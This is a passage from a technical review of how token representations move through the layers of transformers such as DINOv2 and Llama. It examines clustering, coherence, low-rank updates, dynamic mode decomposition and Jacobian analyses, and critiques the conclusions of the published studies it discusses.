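where C and a are positive constants that do not depend on T. The gap is therefore tiny in the middle layers of a deep network but can be large near the beginning and the end. The tokens first gather, then stay together, and may leave the clustered state in the last layers. The penalty favours this order because the network can leave most of the work to attention and use its feed-forward weights only where they affect the output most.

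The proof requires tokens that start with some bias towards a cluster and a loss that does not vary too much relative to the penalty. The bound allows the late departure but does not require it. A separate result shows that even a single training step can cause one. In simulations of 64 tokens on a circle, all 20 runs at the standard settings showed the three stages. Making the network deeper lengthened the middle stage but not the other two. Isobe and colleagues did not test pretrained transformers.

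Tokens can leave the clustered state without spreading out. In one experiment, the loss was lowest when all the tokens turned together to a new direction, at right angles to the one favoured by attention. Their motion could then be highly coherent even though attention was pulling them the other way.

### Does DINOv2 show a mean-field effect?

Jacobs and colleagues describe the late patch motion in DINOv2 as "reminiscent of a mean-field effect". Mathematically, a system is mean-field if each particle's motion depends only on its own position and the distribution of all the particles. Attention without masking has this form, and the feed-forward step depends only on the token itself, so every layer of DINOv2 is mean-field by design, whether or not the patches move coherently. The version of the particle model in which tokens repel one another is also mean-field.

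Mathematicians also use the term for the limit of infinitely many particles. This limit may describe an image poorly. For randomly placed tokens, Geshkovski and colleagues cite a sampling error that shrinks like n^(−1/(d−1)), where n is the number of tokens and d is the number of dimensions. With 256 patches and 1,536 dimensions, that factor is 0.996, so the error is hardly smaller than for a single token. The error would be smaller if the patches occupied fewer dimensions, and the theorems for finitely many tokens do not rely on the limit.

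The more informative comparison is with gathering through mutual attraction, for which the particle model makes a specific prediction about coherence. Suppose that every pair of n tokens has the same cosine ρ, and let m be the average of the tokens. Both |m|² and x_i · m then equal

q = (1 + (n − 1)ρ)/n

With identity matrices, attention turns token i in the direction m − q x_i. The average of these directions is (1 − q)m, and the cosine between any one of them and the average is

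κ = √(1 − q)

Coherence therefore falls as the tokens gather, because they approach their meeting point from different sides. For 256 tokens that start at right angles, with β = 0 and normalisation after each step, the equations give:

| Time | Cosine between two tokens | Coherence |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.998 |
| 1 | 0.02 | 0.99 |
| 2 | 0.17 | 0.91 |
| 3 | 0.61 | 0.62 |
| 4 | 0.92 | 0.28 |
| 5 | 0.99 | 0.11 |

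Changing β or normalising before each step affects how quickly the tokens pass through these values, but not the relation between the last two columns. In DINOv2 Giant, coherence moves in the opposite direction, rising sharply and peaking late. The simplest form of the particle model therefore doesn't explain the measurement, and high coherence in the last layers is evidence against this kind of gathering.

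| | Particle model with identity matrices | DINOv2 |
|---|---|---|
| Cosines between patches | Rise towards 1 | Not reported by Jacobs and colleagues |
| Coherence | Falls as tokens gather | Rises and peaks late |
| Final state | All tokens alike | Patches differ enough for segmentation |
| Weights | The same at every depth | Different in each layer |
| Feed-forward steps | None | One in each layer |
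| Depth | Unlimited | 40 layers |

The patches could also gather in other ways. If they already pointed in similar directions and all moved towards a distant target, their updates would be nearly parallel, but they could still end up closer together. The class token, a register or a strong direction of the value matrix could be that target. Feed-forward steps could also push all the patches in the same direction, as in the experiment by Isobe and colleagues.

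In the particle model, perpendicular tokens can gather within about five units of time when attention is broad. Forty layers could therefore be enough if their updates are large, which weakens the objection that depth is limited. With sharp attention, the tokens might remain in several clusters. That would fit DINOv2 better, since patches from the same object could become alike without merging with the background, but coherence across the whole image would then need another explanation.

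Two measurements would help identify why the patches move together. Researchers could compute the cosines between patches at each layer and compare the measured coherence with √(1 − q), using the average cosine as ρ. They could also calculate coherence separately for attention and feed-forward updates. If most of the common motion came from the feed-forward updates, attention drawing the patches towards one another could not be the main cause.

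## Low-rank updates in the last layers

Coherence measures how much tokens move in one shared direction, so it can miss a layer that moves them along several shared directions, some one way and some another. The rank of the updates is roughly the number of those directions. Jacobs and colleagues found that in DINOv2 Giant this rank falls steadily with depth to about six in the final phase, although each vector has 1,536 coordinates. They consider this consistent with convergence to low-dimensional attractors.

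### Counting directions with singular values

The token updates form a matrix U with one row per token. For any direction, we can square each update's component along it and add up the squares. The largest singular value of U, σ_1, is the square root of the largest such sum. The next, σ_2, is the square root of the largest sum among directions perpendicular to the first, and so on. The squares of all the singular values add up to the total squared length of the rows. If every token had the same update, only σ_1 would be nonzero.

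The ordinary rank is the number of singular values that are not zero. A trace of noise can make all of them nonzero, which is why *Mixtures of Subspaces for Bandwidth Efficient Context Parallel Training* (2026) uses the stable rank instead:

stable rank = ‖U‖_F² / ‖U‖_2² = (σ_1² + σ_2² + …) / σ_1²

Here ‖U‖_F² is the sum of all squared entries and ‖U‖_2 is σ_1. The stable rank depends only on how much of the total lies along the strongest direction. The effective rank also takes account of how the rest is distributed. It turns the singular values into shares p_k that add up to 1 and takes the exponential of their entropy:

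effective rank = exp(−Σ p_k log p_k)

If m singular values are equal and the others are zero, both measures give m.

Researchers calculate the shares in two ways. Wang, Ge and colleagues (2025), in *Dimensional Collapse in Transformer Attention Outputs*, divide each singular value by the sum of them all. Fernando and Guitchounts square the singular values first, as do Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs*. The choice can change the answer enormously:

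| Singular values | Rank | Stable rank | Effective rank, squared values | Effective rank, unsquared values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4, 2, 2, 1 | 4 | 1.56 | 2.72 | 3.57 |
| 100, then 4,095 ones | 4,096 | 1.41 | 20 | 3,759 |

The stable rank is never above the effective rank from squares, which is never above the one from unsquared values.

### What the DINOv2 matrix contains

Each row of the matrix that Jacobs and colleagues analysed is the change in a token's direction, x̂_i(ℓ+1) − x̂_i(ℓ). A token that turns by 10 degrees gives a row of length 0.17, however long its vector is. Working with directions also removes most of an update's component along the token's existing vector. If a layer doubled 256 perpendicular tokens and added the same small vector to each, the vector updates would point in 256 different directions, but the directional updates would be nearly identical. In work by He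 and colleagues on two Qwen3 models, updates had large components along the existing vector at every depth sampled. If DINOv2 has them too, the rank of its vector updates could be far above six.

Jacobs and colleagues give a formula for the stable rank but not for the effective rank. They also don't state which tokens supply the rows, whether the rows come from one image or many, or whether they subtracted the mean update. These details affect what the result means. For example, if the rows are the patches of one image, those patches share about six directions, but another image could use six different ones. The finding would be much stronger if the rows came from thousands of images, because all those images would then share the same six.

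*Head Dimension Matters in Language Models for Long-Context Retrieval* (2026) averages the ordered singular values over examples and then computes one effective rank. This can give a different result from computing each example's effective rank and averaging those. Neither method measures whether the examples share directions.

A low stable rank can also arise without training. *When do spectral gradient updates help in deep learning?* (2025) proves that in a randomly initialised transformer, the activations inside the feed-forward steps have a stable rank of at most 2π, or about 6.3, at every depth. The bound is for a different matrix, so its closeness to six is probably a coincidence. But the result is a reason to repeat the measurement on an untrained DINOv2, to find out how much of the fall comes from the architecture.

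### How coherence limits the rank

Suppose that N updates all have length a. Let m be the unit vector along their mean, and let c_i be the cosine between update i and m. The coherence κ is the average of the c_i. The squared components along m add up to a² Σ c_i², and an average of squares is at least the square of the average, so this total is at least N a² κ². No direction has a larger total than σ_1². Therefore

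σ_1² ≥ N a² κ²

stable rank = N a² / σ_1² ≤ 1/κ²

Even a coherence of 0.4 limits the stable rank to 6.25 or less, so the falling rank and rising coherence in DINOv2 are partly the same finding.

Low rank does not imply high coherence, however. If 140 patches move in one direction and 116 move in exactly the opposite direction, the stable rank is 1 but the coherence is only 0.09. The bound can also fail if the updates differ greatly in length. Suppose 236 patches have the same small update and the other 20 have updates 20 times as long. If those 20 form ten pairs of opposite updates, with the pairs perpendicular to one another, the coherence is 0.92 and the stable rank is about 10.

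The bound also lets us check whether the stable rank and the coherence are consistent. If both were computed from the same updates, and these are equally long, a stable rank of six limits the coherence to at most 0.41. If the late coherence of the patches is well above 0.41, then the two measurements were computed from different rows, the update lengths vary a lot, or Jacobs and colleagues subtracted the mean before computing the rank.

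Coherence restricts the effective rank much less than it restricts the stable rank. With 256 patches and a coherence of 0.4, the mean direction holds 16 per cent of the total squared length, and the other 84 per cent could be spread evenly over 255 directions. The stable rank would then be 6.25, but the effective rank would be 163, even if computed from squared singular values. The coherence would have to reach about 0.88 to force the effective rank down to six, and the stable rank would then be below 1.3. Since both measures are near six in DINOv2, the updates seem to occupy about six directions of similar strength, which coherence alone would not produce.

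### Subtracting the mean update

How much it matters to subtract the mean update depends on the rest of the spectrum, as two invented sets of 256 updates show:

| Updates | Stable rank | Effective rank, squared values | Stable rank without the mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean holds 16%, the rest spread evenly over 255 directions | 6.25 | 163 | 255 |
| Six equally strong directions, one of them the mean | 6 | 6 | 5 |

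*ResWAM* (2026) subtracts the mean when it measures how DINOv3 features change over time in robot recordings, so that a component shared by all tokens does not count as a direction. In DINOv2, the low effective rank fits the second row of the table better, so subtracting the mean would probably change little. If Jacobs and colleagues had already subtracted it, the bound would not apply, and the low rank would be a separate finding from the coherence.

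### Very large activations

One very long token can make a whole matrix look low-rank. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues proved this for representations. Let M be the squared length of one token and R the summed squared lengths of the others. Let α be the average squared cosine between the others and that token, weighted by their squared lengths. Then σ_1² ≥ M + αR, which gives

stable rank ≤ (M + R) / (M + αR)

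If one token's vector is 100 times as long as each of 260 others, the stable rank is at most 1.03, even if the others are all perpendicular to it.

This happens in language models, where the first token's vector often becomes extremely long in the early layers. In Llama 3 8B, the entropy of the representations normally drops to 0.02 bits. When Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues removed the feed-forward update to the first token in the first layer, the entropy stayed at 0.4 to 0.5 bits, so most of the apparent collapse came from that one token.

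The DINOv2 measurement largely avoids this problem because it scales every token to length 1. A token that turns sharply can still contribute a long row, but one class token among 256 patches has limited influence. If the class token turned by 60 degrees and each patch by 10, the class token would contribute 11 per cent of the total squared length.

Scaling the tokens does not remove coordinates that are large in all of them. *Unleashing Diffusion Transformers for Visual Correspondence by Modulating Massive Activations* (2025) found such coordinates in diffusion transformers, a class of image generators, where the same few are very large in every patch. The paper contrasts this with language models, where large activations occur mainly in special tokens, and with vision transformers, where they tend to occur in uninformative patches.

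If DINOv2 had such a coordinate and its share of each vector's squared length grew, all the patches would turn towards the same axis. Suppose the share rises from 50 to 80 per cent in one layer, while the remaining parts of 256 patch vectors stay perpendicular to one another. The directional updates then have a stable rank of 2.9 but an effective rank of 72, computed from squared singular values. A single growing coordinate could therefore explain a low stable rank, but not an effective rank near six. Several such coordinates might explain both, so the ranks are worth recomputing without the largest coordinates.

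In *The Residual Stream's Effective Depth*, Gahtan, Galil and Bronstein (2026) applied controls of this kind to sixteen language models. They measured how similar the representations are across layers and converted this into an effective number of distinct layers. If the updates of different layers were perpendicular and equally large, this number would still be below 2, because each layer keeps everything the earlier ones added. Fifteen of the models scored 20 to 44 per cent below this reference value, and Gemma 3 12B scored 18 per cent above it. All sixteen scored below it after the tokens were scaled to equal length or the strongest principal component was removed. In Llama 3.1 8B, leaving out the first token widened the gap from 24 to 41 per cent. Large activations therefore did not cause the effect, although they changed its size and, in one model, its sign.

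### Four objects that can lose rank

Researchers use "low rank" for the representations, the updates, the weights and the map from an early disturbance to the output. Any of these can have low rank while another has high rank, as four invented layers acting on 256 tokens illustrate:

| What happens | Low rank | High rank |
|---|---|---|
| Perpendicular tokens all receive the same fixed vector | Updates | Representations, disturbance map |
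| Tokens share one long vector, and each receives a different short update | Representations (stable rank) | Updates |
| Identical tokens pass through an identity weight matrix | Representations, updates | Weights |
| Each token jumps to its own fixed target, wherever it was | Disturbance map | Updates |

The final representations of DINOv2 do not appear to have low rank. *Residual-Stream Burden Shapes Representation Learning in Diffusion Transformers* (2026) analysed 25.6 million final patch tokens from DINOv2-Base and found that it took 563 of the 768 possible directions to account for 90 per cent of their variance, although the tokens had first been normalised, which may have evened out large coordinates. Tomar and colleagues estimated the intrinsic dimension of the complete set of patch tokens in H0-mini, a vision transformer for tissue images. This measure uses the distances between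 neighbouring images and can detect a curved surface that a count of straight directions would miss. The estimate rose from 70 at layer 2 to 110 at layer 7 and was still 107 at layer 9.

The most detailed figures for updates come from language models. Wang and colleagues collected 10 million vectors at each of several points in the network and subtracted their mean. In Llama 3.1 8B, which has 4,096 dimensions, the effective rank of the attention output rose from 2,351 at layer 7 to 2,654 at layer 23. The feed-forward output generally used about 90 per cent of the dimensions, but its rank was lower in the last two layers. These numbers can't be compared directly with the six in DINOv2, because Wang and colleagues used unsquared singular values, pooled many texts and analysed vector updates.

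In the same data, though, the updates can have a higher rank than the representations. In the middle layer of Qwen3-4B, the representations have an effective rank of 990, compared with 1,122 for the attention output and 1,485 for the feed-forward output.

Some weights have low rank by design. *The Residual Stream Is All You Need* (2026) notes that the matrix an attention head uses to compare tokens cannot have a rank above the head's width. DINOv2-Base splits 768 dimensions among 12 heads, so its limit is 64. Other weights lose directions through training. Wang and colleagues attribute much of the low rank of attention outputs to the matrix that combines the heads, because that matrix strongly shrinks some directions.

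Fernando and Guitchounts found that the disturbance map in Llama 3.1 8B has an effective rank of 6.7. This rank describes the response to small changes, not the directions in which tokens normally move.

An update with a lower rank can raise the rank of the representations more than an update with a higher rank does. In the middle layer of Pythia 2.8B, Wang and colleagues found an effective rank of 1,670 for the attention output and 2,252 for the feed-forward output. *How Language Models Compress and Compare* (2026) studied the same model and Qwen2.5-7B at the layer where the representations are most compressed. On average, attention raised the effective rank of the representations there by 5 per cent, and the feed-forward step lowered it by 7 per cent. If Pythia's middle layer and its most compressed layer behave alike, attention raises the effective rank of the representations even though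 its output has a lower effective rank than the feed-forward output.

### Low rank and redundant layers

Viespoli and Nanni (2026), in *Retraining-Free Depth Pruning of Vision Transformers*, removed 20 per cent of the layers of DINOv2 Giant without retraining it and lost less than 1 per cent of its ImageNet accuracy. They chose layers whose output pointed almost the same way as their input, so their criterion finds layers that turn tokens only slightly, whether or not the updates are low-rank. A late layer with a low-rank update could still be essential. For example, a layer that turned every token by 45 degrees in the same direction would have a rank-one update, but removing it could greatly reduce accuracy. In DINOv2-Small, the last layer was the one that Cannistraci and colleagues could not replace with a fitted matrix without a large loss of accuracy.

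The evidence from language models is mixed. Hu, Zhou and Zhang (2025), in *What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?*, found that Qwen2.5 models of different sizes leave a similar share of their depth underused, and that harder tasks do not make them use more layers. *When Does Sparsity Mitigate the Curse of Depth in LLMs* (2026) found that 14 layers of a 32-layer model contributed little, while all layers of a 12-layer model mattered. But *Post-LayerNorm Is Back* (2026) reports that removing a single layer did more damage the deeper that layer was, except for the first layer.

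Even if these layers were redundant, that would not be evidence of attraction, because an attractor requires disturbances to shrink, and a layer that does almost nothing passes them on almost unchanged.

Directions that account for little of the squared length can also matter a lot. Wang and colleagues removed directions from the feed-forward output of Llama 3.1 8B, starting with the weakest, and had to keep 95 per cent of them to recover 99 per cent of the model's performance. So six strong directions could dominate the late updates in DINOv2 while the weaker ones still carried details needed for segmentation.

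### From low rank to an attractor

On their project page, Jacobs and colleagues go further than in the paper and write that late updates "collapse into low-rank attractors". But an attractor is a set of states, and the rank describes only the directions of the updates. Both ranks would stay the same if every update were a thousand times larger.

Motion that never settles can also have low rank. For example, if all the tokens' directions rotate by 20 degrees per layer in one shared plane, every update lies in that plane. The rank is then at most 2 at every layer, but the tokens never stop moving. If they start close together in the plane, their coherence is also near 1. So late layers could show both falling rank and rising coherence just because they begin to move all the tokens in the same way.

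A better argument for attraction is that differences in a contracting system disappear fastest along the most strongly contracted directions, so the remaining motion lies along those that contract slowly. If each step reduces three coordinates to 80, 50 and 20 per cent of their previous values, and the starting points are spread equally in all three, the stable rank of the updates falls from 1.45 to 1.06 after five steps. The updates also shrink to 7 per cent of their original length.

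DINOv2 does not clearly show this shrinking. Its class token turns late, its angular speeds are nearly constant within phases, and Tomar and colleagues measured large late patch updates in the 12-layer model.

Language models also combine low rank with large updates. In *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models*, Lombardo, Trimigno and Cagnoni (2026) used linear maps trained to predict the next token from each layer to divide the layers of eight Qwen2.5 and OLMo 2 models into three phases. In the final phase, which covered 21 per cent of the depth on average, the updates were large and had low rank. They interpret these updates as writing the chosen token in the form that the output layer reads. The last layers of DINOv2 could similarly be converting their tokens into the form that its training objective rewards, which would not require an attractor.

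Low-rank updates also limit how far the representations can collapse. *Rank, Head-Channel Non-Identifiability, and Symmetry Breaking* (2026) states the relevant inequality for any two matrices A and B:

|rank(A) − rank(B)| ≤ rank(A + B) ≤ rank(A) + rank(B)

Adding an update matrix of rank six to the matrix of token directions can lower that matrix's rank by at most six. Bringing 256 independent patches down to a six-dimensional set would therefore take at least 42 such layers, more than DINOv2 Giant has. The measured ranks are approximate, so weaker components of the updates could lower the rank faster. But if the updates in the final phase stay within the same six directions, every difference between tokens in other directions remains at the output.

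Researchers could run a more specific test than adding random noise by finding the six directions in the final phase, then disturbing a token once within them and once outside them. If only the disturbance within them shrinks, the layers contract the tokens along a few directions and preserve the rest. If neither shrinks, the low rank reflects shared motion without attraction.

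## Linear descriptions of the motion through depth

Any smooth map acts like a matrix on small enough changes, so a matrix can show which disturbances shrink and which persist. Researchers have used matrices in two main ways to describe how states change through depth. Dynamic mode decomposition fits one matrix to the states a network actually passes through, while the Jacobian describes how a single layer would respond to a small change in its input. The two methods can lead to opposite conclusions about whether a network pulls nearby states together.

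### Fitting one matrix to a path

Dynamic mode decomposition (DMD), a method from fluid mechanics, fits a single matrix A that maps each state to the next, so that x(ℓ+1) ≈ A x(ℓ) at every layer. If the columns of X_1 are the states x(0) to x(L−1) and the columns of X_2 are the states x(1) to x(L), then A is the matrix that brings A X_1 as close as possible to X_2.

In a large network this problem has too many solutions. For DINOv2 Giant, A has about 2.4 million entries, while the 40 steps of one path supply only about 61,000 numbers. If the first 40 vectors are linearly independent, some matrix reproduces the path exactly, whatever the layers do. DMD therefore keeps only the r directions along which the states are largest. It writes X_1 as UΣVᵀ, its singular value decomposition, keeps the r largest singular values and computes a small r by r matrix:

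Ã = U_rᵀ X_2 V_r Σ_r⁻¹

Each eigenvalue λ_i of Ã belongs to a mode φ_i, a fixed pattern in the full space, and the path becomes a sum of modes:

x(ℓ) ≈ λ_1^ℓ b_1 φ_1 + … + λ_r^ℓ b_r φ_r

The number b_i is the initial strength of mode i. A mode fades if its eigenvalue has magnitude below 1, persists if the magnitude is 1 and grows if it is above 1. Complex eigenvalues come in pairs, and each pair describes rotation in a plane. The pair's angle from the positive real axis is the rotation per layer.

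A path that settles shows how this works. Let x(ℓ) = a + 0.5^ℓ b, where a stays and b fades. With a = (1, 0) and b = (0, 1), the first three states are (1, 1), (1, 0.5) and (1, 0.25). The only matrix that turns the first into the second and the second into the third is

A = [1, 0; 0, 0.5]

where the semicolon separates the rows. Its eigenvalues are 1, for the part that stays, and 0.5, for the part that fades. The same holds for any a and b that point along different lines, because A must then satisfy Aa = a and Ab = 0.5b.

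These eigenvalues do not show what would happen to a disturbed state. In the earlier toy example, suppose both systems start at (0, 3). System A then follows (4, 0) + 0.5^ℓ (−4, 3), and system B, whose steps ignore the position, follows (4, 3) + 0.5^ℓ (−4, 0). DMD gives the eigenvalues 1 and 0.5 for both, although a disturbance halves at every step in A and never shrinks in B.

### The fit to DINOv2

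Jacobs and colleagues fitted DMD separately to the class token, the average of the four registers and the average of the patch tokens. They scaled each vector to length 1 at every layer and kept ten directions. The eigenvalues lay just inside the unit circle, near the positive real axis. The class token's eigenvalues were closest to 1, the registers' were somewhat more dispersed, and the patches' had the widest range of angles and the strongest contraction. They interpret this as weak contraction on the sphere, with the class token having the longest memory.

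Scaling the states to length 1 explains much of the result. A mode that grew by 20 per cent per layer would be almost 1,500 times larger after 40 layers, which is possible in a vector of fixed length only if the mode started very small. If every mode faded quickly, the vector would shrink. At least one eigenvalue therefore has to be near 1 in size. Jacobs and colleagues acknowledge in their appendix that working on the sphere explains why the eigenvalues stay within the unit circle.

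The restriction to ten directions pushes the other eigenvalues towards 1 as well. Suppose a vector of length 1 turns by the same angle at each of 40 steps, always into a new dimension, so that nothing attracts it. The eigenvalues of a ten-direction fit then average 0.91, whether the angle is 10 or 30 degrees. This is because the ten strongest directions capture the slowest changes along the path, which look nearly constant from one step to the next. A fit that kept all 40 directions would have one eigenvalue equal to the cosine of the angle and 39 equal to zero. A ten-direction fit thus gives eigenvalues near 1 even when nothing attracts the vector.

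A direction can keep moving from layer to layer even when the eigenvalues are close to the positive real axis. For example, a steady rotation of 10 degrees per layer in one plane never settles, but its eigenvalues, 0.985 ± 0.174i, are close to that axis.

The order of the token types is also hard to interpret. Registers turn least from layer to layer, so if eigenvalues near 1 meant a settled direction, theirs should be the closest to 1. But a plot of eigenvalues shows all ten modes equally, however little of the vector each one makes up. A register could lie almost entirely along one mode with an eigenvalue of 1, while the other nine described tiny movements that fade quickly. Weighting each eigenvalue by the strength of its mode would show which modes make up most of the vector.

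Averaging the patches hides any motion that cancels between them. If one patch turns clockwise by 2 degrees per layer and another turns anticlockwise at the same rate from the same starting direction, their average keeps that direction for all 40 layers. DMD returns an eigenvalue of 1 for the average, but a complex pair for either patch alone. Averaging also removes the differences between patches, which segmentation depends on. The three groups are averaged over different numbers of tokens (one, four and 256), which may contribute to the differences between their spectra.

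Finally, using a single matrix for all 40 layers is hard to reconcile with the block-recurrent hypothesis, in which each phase applies its own map. Jacobs and colleagues report the matrix's eigenvalues but not how accurately it predicts the next state, so it is unclear how much accuracy is lost by ignoring the phases.

### Koopman operators and fits to many inputs

The theory behind DMD explains why a matrix might describe a nonlinear network at all. If F is the map from one state to the next, the Koopman operator K acts on functions of the state instead of on the state:

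(Kg)(x) = g(F(x))

This operator is always linear, even if F is not. For example, the map F(x) = x² on positive numbers is nonlinear, but log x doubles at each step, so the function g(x) = log x is an eigenfunction of K with eigenvalue 2. However, K acts on an infinite-dimensional space of functions. DMD approximates it using a finite set of functions, which in the simplest case are the coordinates of the state.

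Aswani, Jabari and Shafique (2024) had already used this connection in *Representing Neural Network Layers as Linear Operations via Koopman Operator Theory* to express neural network layers as linear operations. But a single Koopman operator describes one map applied repeatedly. Kim, Taniguchi and colleagues (2026) point out in *Residual Koopman Spectral Profiling for Predicting and Preventing Transformer Training Instability* that layers with different weights each need their own operator.

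Kim and colleagues fitted one matrix per layer, using the states of many inputs before and after that layer. They did this before training to predict which networks would become unstable. They scored each network by the share of eigenvalues with a magnitude between 0.90 and 1.05, because the corresponding modes barely damp a disturbance. A run that later diverged had a higher score than one that did not with a probability of 0.995.

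Their design tests for attraction better than a fit to one path does. They subtracted the average state over all inputs at each layer, so the matrix describes how the differences between inputs change. With many starting points, this fit would give 0.5 for system A and 1 for system B. The same fit to one type of token in DINOv2 would be harder to interpret, because two images differ in all their tokens. The class tokens of two images could move apart because of information from the patches, even if the layer damped any disturbance of the class token itself.

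Kayal and Dashti applied dynamic mode decomposition (DMD) to trained language models in *Decoding Transformer Dynamics via Koopman Subspaces* (November 2026). For each of 57 exam subjects, they fitted a single matrix with 100 directions to all the layer transitions of 100 prompts. In Qwen2.5-3B, these matrices predicted the next state with an average error of 18 per cent of the state's length. The fit failed at the first layer and was weaker at the last, but the variance explained (1 minus the squared relative error) was about 0.99 at most layers in between.

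That number is less impressive than it looks, because predicting no change at all also explains 0.99 of the variance by this measure if a layer's update is a tenth as long as the vector. Kayal and Dashti compared the two predictions on five subjects. The matrix had an average error of 0.190, against 0.245 for predicting no change, so one linear map reduces the error by 22 per cent, which is a modest gain.

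They also tried a nonlinear version of DMD, whose best error was 0.64. This is much worse than predicting no change, so the nonlinear functions they chose were probably unsuitable, and the result is weak evidence about whether the layers are linear.

The 50 strongest modes of a subject's matrix identified the subject. When Kayal and Dashti fitted separate matrices to two halves of the prompts, the modes from one half matched the same subject in the other half 97 per cent of the time. However, the modes depend on the states themselves as well as on how the states change. They did not test whether the average state, which contains no information about motion, would identify subjects equally well.

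Linear maps also show little advantage over leaving the representation unchanged in DINOv2 Giant. Viespoli and Nanni compared removing layers with replacing the same number by a fitted linear map, using Cannistraci and colleagues' method. Accuracy did not differ significantly between the two when they removed or replaced up to a fifth of the layers. The two methods chose different layers, so the comparison does not isolate the difference between the map and the identity. Still, it suggests that the layers easiest to describe linearly are those that do little.

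### The response of a single layer

The Jacobian of layer ℓ at a given input is the matrix of all the partial derivatives of its output. For a small disturbance e,

e(ℓ+1) ≈ J_ℓ e(ℓ), with J_ℓ = I + R_ℓ

The identity matrix I comes from the skip connection, and R_ℓ is the Jacobian of the layer's update. In the toy example, the Jacobian of every step is half the identity in system A and the identity in system B, so it distinguishes the two systems, which DMD cannot do.

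Fernando and Guitchounts computed Jacobians for Llama 3.1 8B, OLMo 3 7B and Gemma 4 E4B, using the last token of each of 1,000 Wikipedia passages. They passed each token's vector through a layer on its own, so it could attend only to itself. Their Jacobians therefore leave out how changing the token's vector affects what it takes from its context. They computed singular values for each passage separately, but eigenvalues only for the average of the 1,000 Jacobians.

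About 98 per cent of the eigenvalues came in complex pairs, in every model and at every layer. Fernando and Guitchounts conclude that trained transformers process information through rotations at every depth. The percentage alone is weak evidence for that, because almost 99 per cent of the eigenvalues are complex in a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix of independent normal random numbers, which has on average only about 51 real ones. They also counted as complex any eigenvalue with an imaginary part above one millionth. A pair such as 1 ± 0.01i passes that threshold but turns a plane by only about half a degree, so the angles of the pairs are a better measure of rotation than their number.

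Another measure changed much more with depth. Fernando and Guitchounts compared the 64 input directions that a layer stretches most with the 64 output directions it maps them to. The overlap between the two sets is 1 for a symmetric matrix and about 0.016 for unrelated directions. In Llama, it rose from 0.04 at layer 2 to 0.70 at layer 29. They describe the early layers as nearly pure rotators and the late ones as nearly symmetric.

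"Rotator" is misleading here because a pure rotation preserves length, while the early layers stretched some directions about a million times more than others. A low overlap means that a layer reads from some directions and writes to others.

The near-symmetry of the late layers comes mainly from the skip connection. Without the identity matrix, the overlap stayed below about 0.20 at every layer, so even the late layers write to different directions from those they read. Their contribution is smaller, though, as R_ℓ fell from 96 to 52 per cent of the size of J_ℓ. To the extent that a late layer resembles the identity, it passes a disturbance on instead of correcting it.

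### Growth that the eigenvalues do not show

Layers that read from some directions and write to others can enlarge a disturbance even if all their eigenvalues are below 1. Take

M = [0.5, 10; 0, 0.5]

Both eigenvalues are 0.5, which suggests that everything halves at each step. But M turns the disturbance (0, 1) into (10, 0.5), which is ten times as long. After n steps the disturbance is

Mⁿ (0, 1) = 0.5ⁿ (20n, 1)

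| Steps | 0 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length of the disturbance | 1 | 10 | 10 | 5 | 1.9 | 0.6 | 0.2 |

The disturbance's long-run behavior matches what the eigenvalues imply, but it takes about eight steps to shrink below its starting size. A matrix that behaves this way is non-normal, meaning it has no complete set of perpendicular eigenvectors. Symmetric matrices and rotations are normal, so they cannot multiply a disturbance at any step by a factor greater than the size of their largest eigenvalue.

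A network of finite depth may end during the temporary growth. If every layer acted like M, noise added one layer before the end would grow tenfold by the output, while noise added eight layers before the end would shrink below its original size. Similarly, late noise changes the final direction of DINOv2's class token more than early noise does. Kim and colleagues also warn, in the context of DMD, that a matrix can temporarily enlarge disturbances even if none of its eigenvalues exceeds 1 in magnitude. Eigenvalues just inside the unit circle would therefore not establish contraction over 40 layers, even if the fit described disturbances.

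Singular values do not have this weakness. The largest singular value of a matrix is the greatest factor by which the matrix can stretch any vector in one application. For M it is just over 10.

### From one layer to the full stack

To follow a disturbance from layer ℓ to the output, one multiplies the Jacobians of all the layers it passes through:

P_ℓ = J_(L−1) … J_(ℓ+1) J_ℓ

Fernando and Guitchounts measured the effective rank of these products, roughly the number of directions that carry most of the response. In Llama it was about 436 for the last layer alone and 6.7 for all 32 layers. They write that only about seven of Llama's 4,096 directions survive to the output. In Gemma the effective rank was 5.9 for all 42 layers.

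A stack of layers can have a low effective rank without shrinking disturbances in any direction. If it stretched seven directions a thousandfold and left the other 4,089 unchanged, its effective rank would be 7.1. Distinguishing amplification from contraction requires the singular values themselves, which must be below 1 for attraction.

Untrained OLMo weights served as a control with the same architecture. The effective rank of the full stack was about 326 before training and 42 after it, so training produced most of the narrowing. The true difference may be larger, because Fernando and Guitchounts kept at most 512 singular values while multiplying the matrices to save computation, which capped the effective rank of a full OLMo stack at 512. The same cap applies to all the Llama figures, including the 436 for its last layer.

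They then tested whether the narrowing depends on non-normality. The Schur decomposition writes any square matrix as

J = Q(Λ + N)Q*

where Λ is diagonal and contains the eigenvalues, N has entries only above the diagonal, and Q changes the coordinates without changing lengths. Setting N to zero makes the matrix normal and leaves its eigenvalues as they were. In the two-by-two example, N is the entry 10. With it, M has an effective rank of 1.00, because it sends nearly everything into one direction. Without it, M is half the identity and has an effective rank of 2.

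Fernando and Guitchounts applied this change to the average Jacobian of every layer and multiplied the results:

| Effective rank of the full stack | N removed | N as trained | N doubled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 45.4 | 7.1 | 2.5 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 314 | 55.5 | 12.4 |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 39.3 | 5.9 | 1.6 |

The trained values differ slightly from those above, most of all for OLMo, but the direction of the effect is the same in all three models. In untrained OLMo, changing N made little difference. Replacing N with random numbers of the same total size raised the effective rank to 216 in Llama and 349 in OLMo, so the overall size of N does not explain the effect, and its specific structure must matter.

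Fernando and Guitchounts write that removing the non-normal part largely eliminates the bottleneck. That describes OLMo better than Llama, where 45 is still a small fraction of the 512 directions the calculation allowed. Much of the narrowing in Llama must come from the eigenvalues or from the way the layers combine.

The experiment is also stronger evidence for amplification than for attraction. As Fernando and Guitchounts restored the non-normal part, the total size of the product grew by several orders of magnitude. The few dominant directions therefore appear to be ones in which the network responds strongly to small changes instead of correcting them.

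Using average Jacobians adds some uncertainty. If a layer rotates a plane 90 degrees clockwise for one text and 90 degrees counterclockwise for another, the two Jacobians add up to zero in that plane. The average then looks as though the layer erased every disturbance there, although it preserves all lengths for each text. Multiplying the Jacobians separately for each text and then averaging the effective ranks would avoid this problem.

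### Why the two methods disagree about rotation

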